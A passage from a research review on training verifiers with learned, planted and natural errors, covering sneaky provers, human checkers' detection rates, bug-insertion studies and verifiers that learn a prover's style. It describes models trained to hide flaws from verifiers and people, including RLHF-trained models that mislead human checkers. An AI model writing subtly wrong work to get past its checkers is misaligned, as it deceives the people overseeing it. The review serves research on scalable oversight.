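A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids these disagreements by checking a proof written in its own language. In the data set behind *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), each example contains a formal proof, a short informal explanation, and a label for whether Lean accepts the proof. Lean doesn't check the explanation, so it may accept a proof whose explanation is bad, or reject one for a technical reason even though the explanation is good.

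Translating an informal argument into Lean adds another source of error. When Lean accepts a proof, it guarantees only the formal statement, which may not express the original claim. Rejection is even weaker evidence of a flaw, because Lean can reject a sound argument that was translated poorly or that omits a routine detail. A generator could therefore win by writing sound arguments that are hard to translate. A proof that a step is false would be a much safer basis for labeling it flawed, but this check would miss invalid reasoning that leads to a true statement.

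No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a model against a critic to write flawed proofs or prose arguments. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an argument writer against an opponent, but to produce examples for software that analyses arguments, not to produce unsound arguments.

The closest work is *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), which trains a misleading critic. When a solver has found the right answer, this critic invents an error in the solution and wins if the solver switches to a wrong answer. The criticism is the flawed argument, and the method labels it as flawed because the solution is correct. But if the method judges a solution only by its final answer, a solution with two errors that cancel out would count as correct, and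 a valid criticism of either error would be labelled as flawed.

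## Tests with human checkers

A labelling rule can show that a solution is wrong, but not how hard the flaw is for a person to notice. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with paid contractors in two campaigns. The larger and more careful campaign left out the sneaky prover, so all their results on people checking sneaky solutions come from the other, a small pilot that they call potentially flawed.

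### The main campaign

In the main campaign, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, an average of a little over 200 each. For each judgement, they saw a grade-school problem with a proposed solution and had 45 seconds to mark the solution true or false, without a calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues paid them for completing tasks, regardless of accuracy, and never told them whether a verdict was correct. To limit learning and fatigue, the researchers capped each contractor's total work at four hours.

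The time limit was deliberately tight. In the published example task, the problem is to find the total weight of five animals and a container. The problem and solution together are about 240 words plus a long chain of sums, which would take most people about a minute to read once. Contractors had instructions to guess if time ran out.

The solutions came from the starting model, the model trained on correctness alone, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. Contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each source. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with those of the correctness-only model. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The drop in accuracy was largest on problems that the model often got wrong. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions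 faster and more accurately each round, and by the end they judged them as well as they judged the starting model's.

The wrong solutions in this campaign were natural errors, since none came from a role that rewarded wrong answers. The correctness-only model's errors were hard to catch at least partly because its writing was hard to follow, so a low detection rate doesn't prove that a flaw is subtle.

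### The pilot with sneaky solutions

In the earlier pilot, 10 contractors had up to one minute to judge each solution. They worked through the rounds in order, starting from round 0, over about a month. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. The sneaky prover had trained only against a small verifier, so if the fall is real, flaws that get past a small model also tend to get past people. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising. They mention the fall in their abstract but give the warning about the pilot only later in the paper.

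Because contractors saw the rounds in order, any change in the contractors over the month looks like a change in the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect learning or fatigue. Learning should make contractors better at spotting flaws, which would hide part of a real fall in accuracy, while fatigue should make them worse, which could lower accuracy even if the solutions stayed equally hard.

Suppose the contractors' accuracy fell by 10 points. If practice had raised it by 5 points, harder solutions must have lowered it by 15. If fatigue had lowered it by 5 points, harder solutions would explain only the other 5. If fatigue had lowered it by 10 points, harder solutions would explain none of the fall.

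Learning could also add to the fall if contractors learned to look for only some kinds of flaw. A contractor who spent the first weeks catching bad arithmetic might check the sums in later solutions and skip the wording. That contractor would then miss flaws in the wording more often than someone new to the task.

In the same pilot, the contractors also checked solutions from the arm without a sneaky role, again in round order, and their accuracy on these did not change significantly over three rounds. Severe fatigue should have lowered accuracy there too, so this is some evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder to check. The evidence is weak because a test with ten people can easily miss a moderate change, and because the no-role solutions might have become easier to check while the contractors grew tired. The lack of a significant change also means there is no good evidence that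 training without roles makes solutions easier for people to judge.

The mix of correct and incorrect solutions also matters, and Kirchner and colleagues describe balancing it only for the main campaign. If nearly all the sneaky solutions in the pilot were wrong, a contractor who rejected everything would have scored close to 100%. The high accuracy might then partly reflect suspicion, and some of the later fall might come from contractors becoming more trusting. Shuffling the rounds and adding correct solutions would have dealt with both problems.

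### How the flaws changed

Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the validity of small portions of each solution. The lowest score in the flawed solutions stayed very low in every round, while the average rose. Suppose GPT-4 gives the four portions of a solution from an early round 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and those of a solution from a late round 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The lowest score is 0.1 both times, but the average doubles from 0.35 to 0.7 because only one portion of the late solution is bad.

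This measure avoids the pilot's ordering problem, but it shows only that the flaws became more local, which doesn't mean they became harder to see. GPT-4 could still find a portion that was clearly wrong, and a prover could raise the average by adding more correct sentences around the same error. Local flaws are convenient for training a critic, though, because the lowest-scoring portion could serve as a rough label for where the error is, which the final-answer check can't provide. The accuracy of that label would still need to be tested.

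Two of the published samples fit this pattern. In one from late in round 0, John takes three exams in 3 hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. The sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts 3 hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. All three calculations are wrong, and a reader who checks any of them will reject the solution.

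In a sample from late in round 3, Tom and Jerry paint three rooms and split the cost. The rooms total 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and ends with $100 each. Apart from some loose wording about rounding, the rest follows correctly from that division. The solution is about twice as long as the one about the exams, and much of the extra text is needless algebra for halving $200.

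The paint error would be easy to miss without a calculator and with only a minute to read 250 words, so "hard for people" in these campaigns means hard for people in a hurry. Anyone with a calculator could catch the error in seconds.

Not every late flaw was subtle. Another sample from late in round 3 concerns firewood burned from November 1 to February 28. The solution counts 11 days in November, subtracts them from February's 28 to get 14 days in total, and then divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67. It also had a high verifier score.

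### How people do on planted flaws

People also miss planted flaws in this kind of problem. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check solutions to problems from the same grade-school collection. The flawed solutions contained nine kinds of planted errors, such as wrong calculations, missing steps and bad unit conversions. Participants had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the wrong step.

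Checkers who read the solutions in plain text were right 73.5% of the time and took about 65 seconds per solution. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had about as long but only had to choose between true and false, so the two accuracy figures aren't comparable. Still, the plain-text checkers got about a quarter of their judgements wrong even though no model had been trained to make the flaws deceptive. So if people miss some of a sneaky prover's flaws, that doesn't show that training made those flaws harder to spot than planted ones.

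Zhou and colleagues also showed the reasoning as an interactive graph, which raised accuracy to 85.6% and cut the time to 58 seconds, so how hard a flaw is to find depends partly on the presentation. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found much larger differences. They took correct solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats, planted one error in some of them, and checked each error by hand. Fifty participants then looked for the wrong step.

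| Format of the reasoning | Found the wrong step | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step by step | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Majority choice from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The individual rates are rough because each participant judged one solution per format in this part of the study, and some of those solutions were sound. The 95.5%, for example, probably means about 21 out of 22. The tasks also differed slightly between formats, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide for chance alone to explain. Participants were also poor judges of what helped them. They most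 often chose the format with smaller problems as the best for locating errors, yet it produced the most false alarms.

The fall in accuracy in the pilot might therefore come from changes in the layout or length of the sneaky solutions rather than from subtler flaws. Testing people on solutions with a single corrupted step would separate these two explanations much better.

None of these detection rates measures whether a flaw resembles a natural error. Lim and colleagues planted their errors because natural ones were hard to control across formats. Kirchner and colleagues had people judge natural errors in one campaign and flaws a model had learned to write in the other, but the time limits and presentation order differed. Even to learn only which kind is harder for people to catch, researchers would need to shuffle both kinds into one test.

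### More time and different rewards

Giving checkers more time may not be enough. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave checkers three minutes to judge an answer about a long text and ten minutes to judge a program. Checkers could write and run their own tests on the programs. The models had been trained on rewards meant to imitate human approval, with no reward for being wrong. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that checkers accepted.

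| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The design avoided some of the pilot's problems. Checkers didn't know which model had written an output, saw each question only once, and earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues also compared the models only on questions that both got wrong. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the checkers wrote, while its wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test.

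However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training code, which made the set-up unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs for one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The human judgements may still be a fair record of how people handled these particular outputs. If so, they show that people with several minutes to check can miss errors selected by a badly broken reward. Either way, they are poor evidence about what ordinary training produces.

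A newer test supports the same conclusion for quick checks. In *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people trusted wrong solutions from a model trained to write them about as much as they trusted ordinary answers.

### What checkers expect to find

In Kirchner and colleagues' main campaign, half of the solutions were wrong. Someone checking a good model's work would find far fewer errors and might stop looking for them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias* (2025) by telling people that a model was right most of the time, but not always. In one experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In practice, people may therefore miss flaws that they usually catch in a test where half of the solutions are wrong.

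A written argument can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, whatever flaw the argument contains. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), groups of 25 people judged eight answers each and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Those who saw the model's reasoning or an explanation accepted more answers as correct, including wrong ones. A sneaky solution may therefore persuade people partly because it shows any working at all. A test can measure this effect only if it also shows people the answer alone.

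In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

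## Comparisons of learned, planted and natural errors

Researchers can test in three ways whether a set of flaws resembles natural errors, and a set can pass one test but fail another.

The simplest comparison is to sort errors into kinds and compare the proportions. If most of a solver's natural errors on pencil problems are misread conditions and few are bad sums, a set of flaws that are mostly bad sums is unnatural by this measure. The result depends on the categories, and two errors of the same kind can differ greatly in how easy they are to catch.

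In a stricter test, a classifier or human judge tries to tell natural errors from generated ones in a mixed set. If the judge does no better than chance, that judge can't detect a difference between the two kinds. Every solution in the test must be flawed, because a classifier that separates generated flawed solutions from correct ones may only be detecting the flaw.

Researchers can also train a separate verifier on each source of flaws and count how many natural errors each one catches. Developers care most about this result, but it measures how useful the flaws are for training and only indirectly how closely they resemble natural errors.

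All of these tests depend on which natural errors the researchers use. A solver that has never trained against a checker makes mistakes, many of them obvious. A solver rewarded for approval, whether from people or a verifier, keeps mainly the mistakes that its checker misses. These still count as natural errors because the solver wasn't rewarded for being wrong. Wen and colleagues found that after training for human approval, their model wrote programs with fewer of the errors that people usually look for. Chandna and colleagues found bugs in the training code, so this is weak evidence about ordinary training, but the mechanism is plausible.

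Learned flaws probably resemble these surviving errors more than they resemble honest mistakes, because in both cases a checker has filtered out the errors it can catch. The match isn't exact, because a solver trained for approval still earns reward for being right. Its errors should therefore cluster on problems it can't solve, while a sneaky prover has to write errors even on problems it finds easy. Wen and colleagues conclude that detecting intended deception is a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect unintended deception.

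### Learned bugs against random bugs

In an early study, Allamanis and colleagues directly compared learned, planted and natural errors in Python code. In BugLab, the selector chooses rewrites that introduce bugs, and the detector has to undo them. The rewrites cover four classes of bug: wrong variables, swapped function arguments, wrong operators and wrong constants.

Ideally, the detector would train on the rewrite it handles worst, but a typical function in the tests allows about 130 rewrites, and trying them all would take too long. The selector therefore proposes five rewrites for each function, and the detector trains on them and on the unchanged function. The selector then trains to choose whichever of the five gave the detector the largest loss.

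For comparison, Allamanis and colleagues trained detectors on randomly chosen rewrites, drawn either once for a fixed set of a million functions or afresh throughout training. They tested two kinds of detector, a graph network and a transformer, on random bugs and on 2,374 real bugs that programmers had fixed in public projects. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the detector found the right place and chose the right repair. (About a tenth of the random test cases contain no bug, and the detector has to recognise that.)

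| Training bugs | Graph network, random bugs | Graph network, real bugs | Transformer, random bugs | Transformer, real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed set | 62.4 | 20.0 | 51.0 | 16.8 |
| Random, drawn afresh | 69.4 | 21.2 | 63.9 | 20.6 |
| Learned selector | 69.6 | 24.2 | 64.0 | 24.0 |
| Learned selector and harmless rewrites | 70.3 | 26.4 | 65.3 | 23.2 |

Drawing fresh random bugs helped mainly on other random bugs. With the graph network, it added 7.0 points on random bugs and 1.2 on real ones. Switching to the learned selector helped mainly on real bugs, adding 0.2 points on random bugs and 3.0 on real ones. With the transformer, the switch added 0.1 and 3.4 points, respectively. The sampling error on each real-bug figure is a little under one point.

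The 26.4% in the last row is the best result on real bugs, but it may not be due to learned bugs alone. In that run, Allamanis and colleagues also varied the training code with rewrites meant to leave its behavior unchanged, such as renaming variables and deleting comments. They didn't use these rewrites with any detector trained on random bugs, and adding them lowered the transformer's score on real bugs.

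Detectors trained on learned bugs were better at telling buggy code from fixed code than those trained on random bugs, although they also raised more false alarms on fixed code. Allamanis and colleagues combined the real bugs with their fixed versions and plotted precision (the share of reports that are right) against recall (the share of bugs found) as the detector's threshold varied. With learned bugs, the area under this curve, which would be 1 for a perfect detector, rose from 0.108 to 0.160 for the graph network and from 0.117 to 0.140 for the transformer. This counts against the explanation that the detectors simply reported bugs more readily. They were still far from usable, since only 19 of 1,000 warnings were real bugs.

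### Did the learned bugs look more natural?

The bugs that the trained selector chose looked slightly less natural than random ones in their mix of kinds. The table shows each kind's percentage of the real bugs, the random test bugs and the selector's bugs, starting with the kind that programmers produced most often.

| Kind of bug | Real | Random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 53.8 | 58.6 | 42.5 |
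| Wrong comparison | 17.1 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Swapped arguments | 11.9 | 8.4 | 23.8 |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 8.1 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Wrong constant | 3.7 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Wrong binary operator | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Wrong assignment | 1.9 | 8.5 | 5.3 |

The share of bugs that would have to change kind for two mixes to match is half the sum of the absolute differences between their columns. This is ½(4.8 + 8.9 + 3.5 + 5.9 + 7.9 + 1.0 + 6.6) = 19.3 points for random bugs and ½(11.3 + 9.7 + 11.9 + 1.7 + 8.7 + 1.1 + 3.4) = 23.9 points for learned bugs. Most of the 4.6-point gap comes from swapped arguments, which the selector chose twice as often as programmers made them. Allamanis and colleagues also conclude that their selector produces bugs that are hard to find but not necessarily realistic.

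The difference between the two distances is small in practice. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of real and generated bugs and must guess which are real from the type of each bug alone. The best possible guesses would be right about 60% of the time with random bugs and 62% with learned ones.

The mix of kinds also explains almost none of the difficulty of real bugs. The best graph network located 96.1% of wrong assignments among the random bugs but only 20.0% among the real ones. The published rates for each kind imply that the network would still locate about 83% of the random test bugs if they had the real mix of kinds, yet it located only 33.5% of the real bugs. The important differences therefore lie within each kind, such as where the bug is and how plausible the surrounding code makes it look.

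Learned bugs became slightly harder to repair as the selector that chose them trained for longer. Allamanis and colleagues ran a fully trained detector on bugs from successive versions of a selector. It correctly located and repaired 64.2% of the bugs chosen after half a day of training and 60.5% of those chosen six days later. The best graph network scored 70.3% on random bugs and 26.4% on real ones, so the learned bugs closed perhaps a fifth of the gap in difficulty between random and real bugs.

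The choice of real bugs may have favored the learned selector. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that programmers catch most such bugs while testing on their own machines. The collection of real bugs contains ones that programmers missed and somebody later noticed. A selector that picks hard bugs imitates that filtering reasonably well. It might be worse at imitating all the mistakes programmers make while typing, including those they correct a minute later.

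### Learned bugs as preparation for real ones

A retest by He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, gave a more mixed result. They trained graph networks on random bugs and on bugs from BugLab, then tested them on real bugs among tens of thousands of functions with no known bug. In some runs they added a second phase of training on several hundred real bugs and a large number of such functions. The table gives the percentage of buggy functions that each detector flagged and the percentage of its flags that were correct.

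| Training | Wrong variable: flagged | Wrong variable: flags right | Wrong operator: flagged | Wrong operator: flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bugs | 36.3 | 1.3 | 42.6 | 5.6 |
| Learned bugs | 50.6 | 1.2 | 55.6 | 3.1 |
| Random, then real bugs | 1.2 | 57.1 | 11.8 | 44.6 |
| Learned, then real bugs | 0.6 | 66.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Training on learned bugs alone made the detector flag many more buggy functions, but it usually pointed to the wrong place in the extra ones. Counting only flags with the right location, recall on wrong variables was 15.8% after training on random bugs and 15.5% after training on learned ones. Recall on wrong operators was 36.5% and 37.3%, respectively. The gain that Allamanis and colleagues found therefore nearly disappears here.

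After the second phase, the detectors differed again on wrong operators. The one that had started on learned bugs flagged nearly three times as many buggy functions as the one that had started on random bugs, and a larger share of its flags were correct. For wrong variables, the two detectors raised only about seven and three flags respectively, too few for a reliable comparison of accuracy.

He and colleagues also checked whether the second phase needed natural errors. Using a stronger detector, they replaced the natural errors with random ones and kept the same large surplus of correct code. For wrong operators, this cut the share of buggy functions flagged from 44.0% to 5.9%, and the share of flags that were correct from 52.3% to 26.9%. The difference came from fewer than 900 natural errors, used after a first phase with about 150,000 planted ones. A developer who can collect a few hundred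 natural errors should probably do so, wherever the rest of the training errors come from.

### Bugs that people insert

People can also make planted flaws harder to catch by testing them against a critic. McAleese and colleagues told their contractors to run a critic on the code they had altered and check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project. They found that testing against the critic made the bugs noticeably subtler. These bugs count as planted because no model learned to write them, but they passed through a filter much like the one that shapes learned flaws.

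Small classifiers trained to tell altered code from good code struggled, and larger ones did better. The small classifiers' difficulty suggests that the altered code had few obvious giveaways, such as crude traces of editing. But the experiment doesn't test whether the bugs resemble natural ones, because a large classifier could succeed by spotting the bug itself. Comparing altered code with naturally buggy code would have answered that question.

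Training on these inserted bugs did help with natural errors. Raters preferred the resulting critic's reviews of natural bugs to human contractors' reviews 63% of the time. The critic also had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Still, its advantage over regular ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs, and it learned not to mention many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted. The mix of error types in training matters more for a critic that has to describe problems in words, because it can learn which ones are worth mentioning.

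McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any altered code. According to automated tests, these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect this was because the ratings used in training were noisier, rather than because planted flaws are better training material than natural errors. Raters agree more often on which critique is better when they know where the bug is, and they had no such reference for the unaltered code. The planted bugs may therefore have been useful mainly because they came with a written description of what was wrong.

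The critics had trouble with natural errors selected for difficulty. McAleese and colleagues repeatedly sampled ChatGPT's answers to a set of difficult programming problems until they had both a passing and a failing program for each. Contractors then had 20 minutes to choose the passing one without running the code. An early critic gave them no significant help. The researchers had used far more computing power to find the programs than to criticise them, so a critic given more might have done better.

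### Planted errors that match a model's own

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* is the best test of whether natural-looking flaws help a detector more than unnatural ones. The researchers worked with three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The planted errors included nearly all the mistakes that the models made on multiplication.

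They first trained models on correct solutions and studied the mistakes these models made. For multiplication, they wrote six rules that imitate those mistakes, such as dropping a carry or changing one digit, and tuned how often each rule applied. They then trained new copies of the models on a mix of solutions, 80% correct and 20% with one to four planted errors. After every planted error, they added an announcement of the mistake and the correct step, and the models learned to produce both.

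To check how well their error rules matched natural errors, the researchers collected 100 multiplication solutions containing such errors from each model. They stopped each solution just before the first wrong step and sampled 10,000 errors from the rules at that point. The model's exact mistake was among them in 95% to 99% of cases.

Training on these errors helped little. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. Detection, measured separately from correction, was also worse on natural errors. On multiplication, gemma-3 reported a mistake after 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 detected 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated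 the same wrong step a quarter of the time. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5's detection rate fell from 94% on planted errors to 8% on natural ones, though the researchers never measured how well their planted Sudoku errors matched natural ones.

One possible reason is that the check covered what the errors looked like but not when they occurred. In the check, the rules generated errors at the exact step where the model had gone wrong, but in training they put errors at random steps. A model might drop a carry only in certain sums where it tends to accept the wrong total, while a random rule drops carries in sums the model usually gets right. The researchers tried more complex ways of choosing the steps, without success, so placement alone may not explain the result.

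A simpler explanation is that the models were looking for the kinds of errors they were prone to make themselves. The natural errors came from copies of the same base model, trained only on correct solutions. If one copy wrote a step because it assigned that step a high probability, the other copy probably would too. This makes the experiment an unusually hard test of planted flaws, since a verifier from a different family might not miss the same errors. The problem also arises outside self-correction. Kirchner and colleagues drew their verifier from the same family as the prover, and the proof writer in *DeepSeekMath-V2* starts from the verifier's weights.

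The researchers also briefly tried prompting a language model to plant more realistic errors. Its output often included an admission that it was making a mistake, or the mistakes looked implausible. A verifier can learn to recognise either problem, so anyone who trains one on flaws produced by prompting should check for both.

### Planted errors as a test of a checker

Planted flaws can also make a finished checker look better than it is. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system in which a language model answers questions by writing database queries. The system uses a score built from several checks to decide whether to show the answer, show it with a warning or withhold it.

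One study planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. If an error changed the query, the researchers ran the new query and had the answering model rewrite its answer to match the result. Checks based on fixed rules, such as whether a table exists, caught every planted error of four kinds. A language model judged the other four kinds, and the system withheld 70% to 90% of those answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the answering model gave when it was trying to be right.

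The system also withheld many right answers. It withheld 33% to 42% of the answers even before the researchers altered them. To correct the figures for this, the last column below gives the increase in the share withheld as a percentage of the answers that the system would otherwise have let through.

| Error | Withheld | Right answers withheld | Extra share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time period | 90.0% | 41.7% | 83% |
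| Planted: wrong calculation, such as a sum instead of an average | 75.0% | 38.3% | 59% |
| Planted: opposite of what the user asked | 75.0% | 33.3% | 63% |
| Planted: part of the question left out | 70.0% | 33.3% | 55% |
| The model's own wrong answers | 43.7% | 35.7% | 12% |

The correction widens the gap, but it is only approximate for the last row. The model's wrong answers come from different questions than its right ones, and may be easier or harder to check for other reasons.

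A language model also supplied the labels, and its mistakes could make the natural errors look harder to catch than they are. A later version of this labeller judged 114 of the answers labelled wrong to be right. If all 114 were right, and the system withheld them as often as other right answers, it would have withheld about 47% of the remaining wrong answers, which barely changes the comparison.

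The planted errors were easier to catch mainly because Venkat and Anjali chose kinds that the checks already covered. The checks for a misread question, a wrong formula and a badly joined table each reported a problem in at most 5.5% of the model's own answers, and many natural errors were of other kinds. Venkat and Anjali describe a query that counts the sites in one state by looking at the location column. The query is valid and counts the entries accurately, but it returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. A person who plants errors by corrupting right answers is unlikely to think of this error, and a checker that sees only the database may have no way to catch it.

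The study shows how misleading planted flaws can be as a measure of a checker's success. A sneaky prover's flaws would have the same weakness if developers used them to test a verifier trained on them. The study can't show that planted flaws make poor training data, because it tests a checker without training one.

### Bugs that agents make by accident

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) collected bugs that a coding agent introduced by accident. They told the agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to add new features to existing software without breaking anything. If a change broke one of the software's tests, they kept the result as a bug. If every test still passed, they had the agent keep changing the code until one failed. For comparison, they also told the same agent to insert subtle bugs on purpose.

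The researchers classified the bugs with help from a language model, and the accidental bugs were closer than the deliberate ones to the mix found in real projects. Most of the deliberate bugs involved inconsistent records of a program's state or unintended changes to shared data. But the prompt for deliberate bugs had included several errors of those kinds as suggestions, so the narrow mix partly reflects the prompt.

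In size, however, the deliberate bugs were closer to real bugs than the accidental ones were. The average accidental bug involved a change of 4,376 tokens across 4.2 files, because it came with a whole new feature. Deliberate bugs averaged 435 tokens and 1.3 files, compared with 394 tokens and 1.2 files for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A classifier could therefore separate accidental bugs from real ones by length alone, even though the accidental bugs arose naturally.

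Sonwane and colleagues then trained models to repair bugs by imitating successful repairs. They started from a 32-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 5,600 repairs and added roughly 1,200 more. Repairs of accidental bugs raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved from 49.9% to 51.9%, a gain of about ten of the 500 problems, while repairs of deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%. A 14-billion-parameter model fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same training on accidental bugs, though it rose to 42.2% with reinforcement learning. The results weakly favor accidental bugs, but the models were learning to repair known bugs, not to notice unknown ones.

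Which bugs were harder also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired more of the deliberate bugs (54.6%, against 41.4% of the accidental ones), while GPT-4o repaired more of the accidental bugs (18.5%, against 13.4% of the deliberate ones). How hard a bug is for one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for another. This matters for learned flaws because a sneaky prover usually trains against a single verifier.

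In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewarding difficulty improves the bugs. They trained one model both to insert bugs and to repair them. The reward for inserting a bug is −1 if the bug fails checks that it breaks working tests. If the bug passes, the reward is −0.8 when the model always or never repairs it, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed. For example, a bug that the model repairs in one attempt out of eight gives a reward of 0.775.

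This reward made almost no difference. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing the checks, regardless of the repair rate, the final model was nearly as good at repairs. They suspect that a single number from a few attempts is too noisy for the model to learn what makes a bug hard. The instructions had a clearer effect. A plain request for bugs produced trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and led to the worst results. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with undoing changes from the project's history worked best.

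Wei and colleagues also reused the model's failed repairs as new bugs. The errors in these repairs are natural, because the model was trying to fix the code, but the code already contained a bug that the model had inserted on purpose. The method adds variety with little extra effort, and the tests confirm that the code is still broken.

The weak effect of the difficulty reward suggests that rewarding sneaky provers may also have little effect, but it doesn't test this directly. The repairing model knew that the code had a bug and saw tests describing the correct behavior, so the inserting model had no reason to hide the bug, whereas a sneaky prover's task is to hide its flaw. The sneaky prover's reward is also less noisy, because a verifier scores each solution separately.

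Researchers can make planted bugs hard to detect without training a generator. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) identified the statements that least influenced a detector's internal representation of a program, and prompted a language model to insert bugs only there. Detectors missed these bugs more often than bugs from two other generators, and people found it harder to decide whether the altered programs were buggy. The researchers aimed to challenge detectors, not to imitate natural errors. Any test of whether learned flaws justify training a generator should therefore compare them with planted flaws of this harder kind, not just random ones.

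### The missing comparison on reasoning

None of these studies compares learned, planted and natural errors on written reasoning or arguments. BugLab covers all three, but only for small bugs in code. In mathematics, SPC and APRM improved detection of human-labelled natural errors, but neither project trained a second verifier on an equal number of planted flaws.

Comparing the three kinds of error would be fairly simple. Researchers could train three copies of the same verifier, one on learned flaws, one on planted flaws and one on natural errors. Each copy would see the same problems, the same number of flawed solutions and the same share of correct ones. Researchers would then test all three on two sets of natural errors, one from solvers never trained against a checker and one from solvers trained to get a verifier's approval. If learned flaws resemble the errors that remain after such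 training, training on them should help more on the second set than on the first.

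## Runs that failed and what made them fail

A fair comparison of learned and planted flaws needs training runs that work, and several published runs failed. Some verifiers stopped improving, some got worse, and some provers ended up writing gibberish. Most of these failures come from side experiments in papers about a method that succeeded, so there is less evidence about them than about the main results.

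### Verifiers that learn who wrote a solution

When a helpful and a sneaky prover train together, most of the right solutions come from the helpful one and most of the wrong solutions from the sneaky one. If the two write differently, a verifier can label most solutions correctly without checking any mathematics. Suppose 95% of the helpful prover's solutions are right, 95% of the sneaky prover's are wrong, and all of the sneaky prover's solutions but none of the helpful prover's have a sentence that begins with "Similarly". A verifier that looks only for that word will be right 95% of the time, but it will accept every error from an ordinary solver that doesn't begin sentences that way.

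Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training very small classifiers to predict which prover had written a solution. They trained a separate classifier for every 400 steps of prover training and measured the area under its ROC curve. This is the chance that the classifier rates a random sneaky solution as more likely to be sneaky than a random helpful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The area was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 during the last round.

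A classifier that small is unlikely to be checking the mathematics, so the early figure probably reflects surface differences such as wording or layout. The late figure is harder to interpret. The sneaky prover took longer to stop giving right answers in later rounds, so for part of the last round the two roles may have looked alike simply because both were solving the problems correctly.

Despite the early separation, the verifiers in the main run became harder to fool. One likely reason is that they also trained on the starting model's solutions, in which right and wrong answers come in the same style. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions written after the provers had fully separated did not make the verifier more robust.

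With the gated reward, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout training, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell between rounds 1 and 3 and started rising again only in round 5. Kirchner and colleagues think each role quickly found a distinct style, which gave the verifier an easy clue unrelated to correctness. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly under this reward, while its scores rose more slowly than under the signed reward. The comparison covers only two rewards, and the researchers say they may have tuned the gated one badly or stopped its training run too early.

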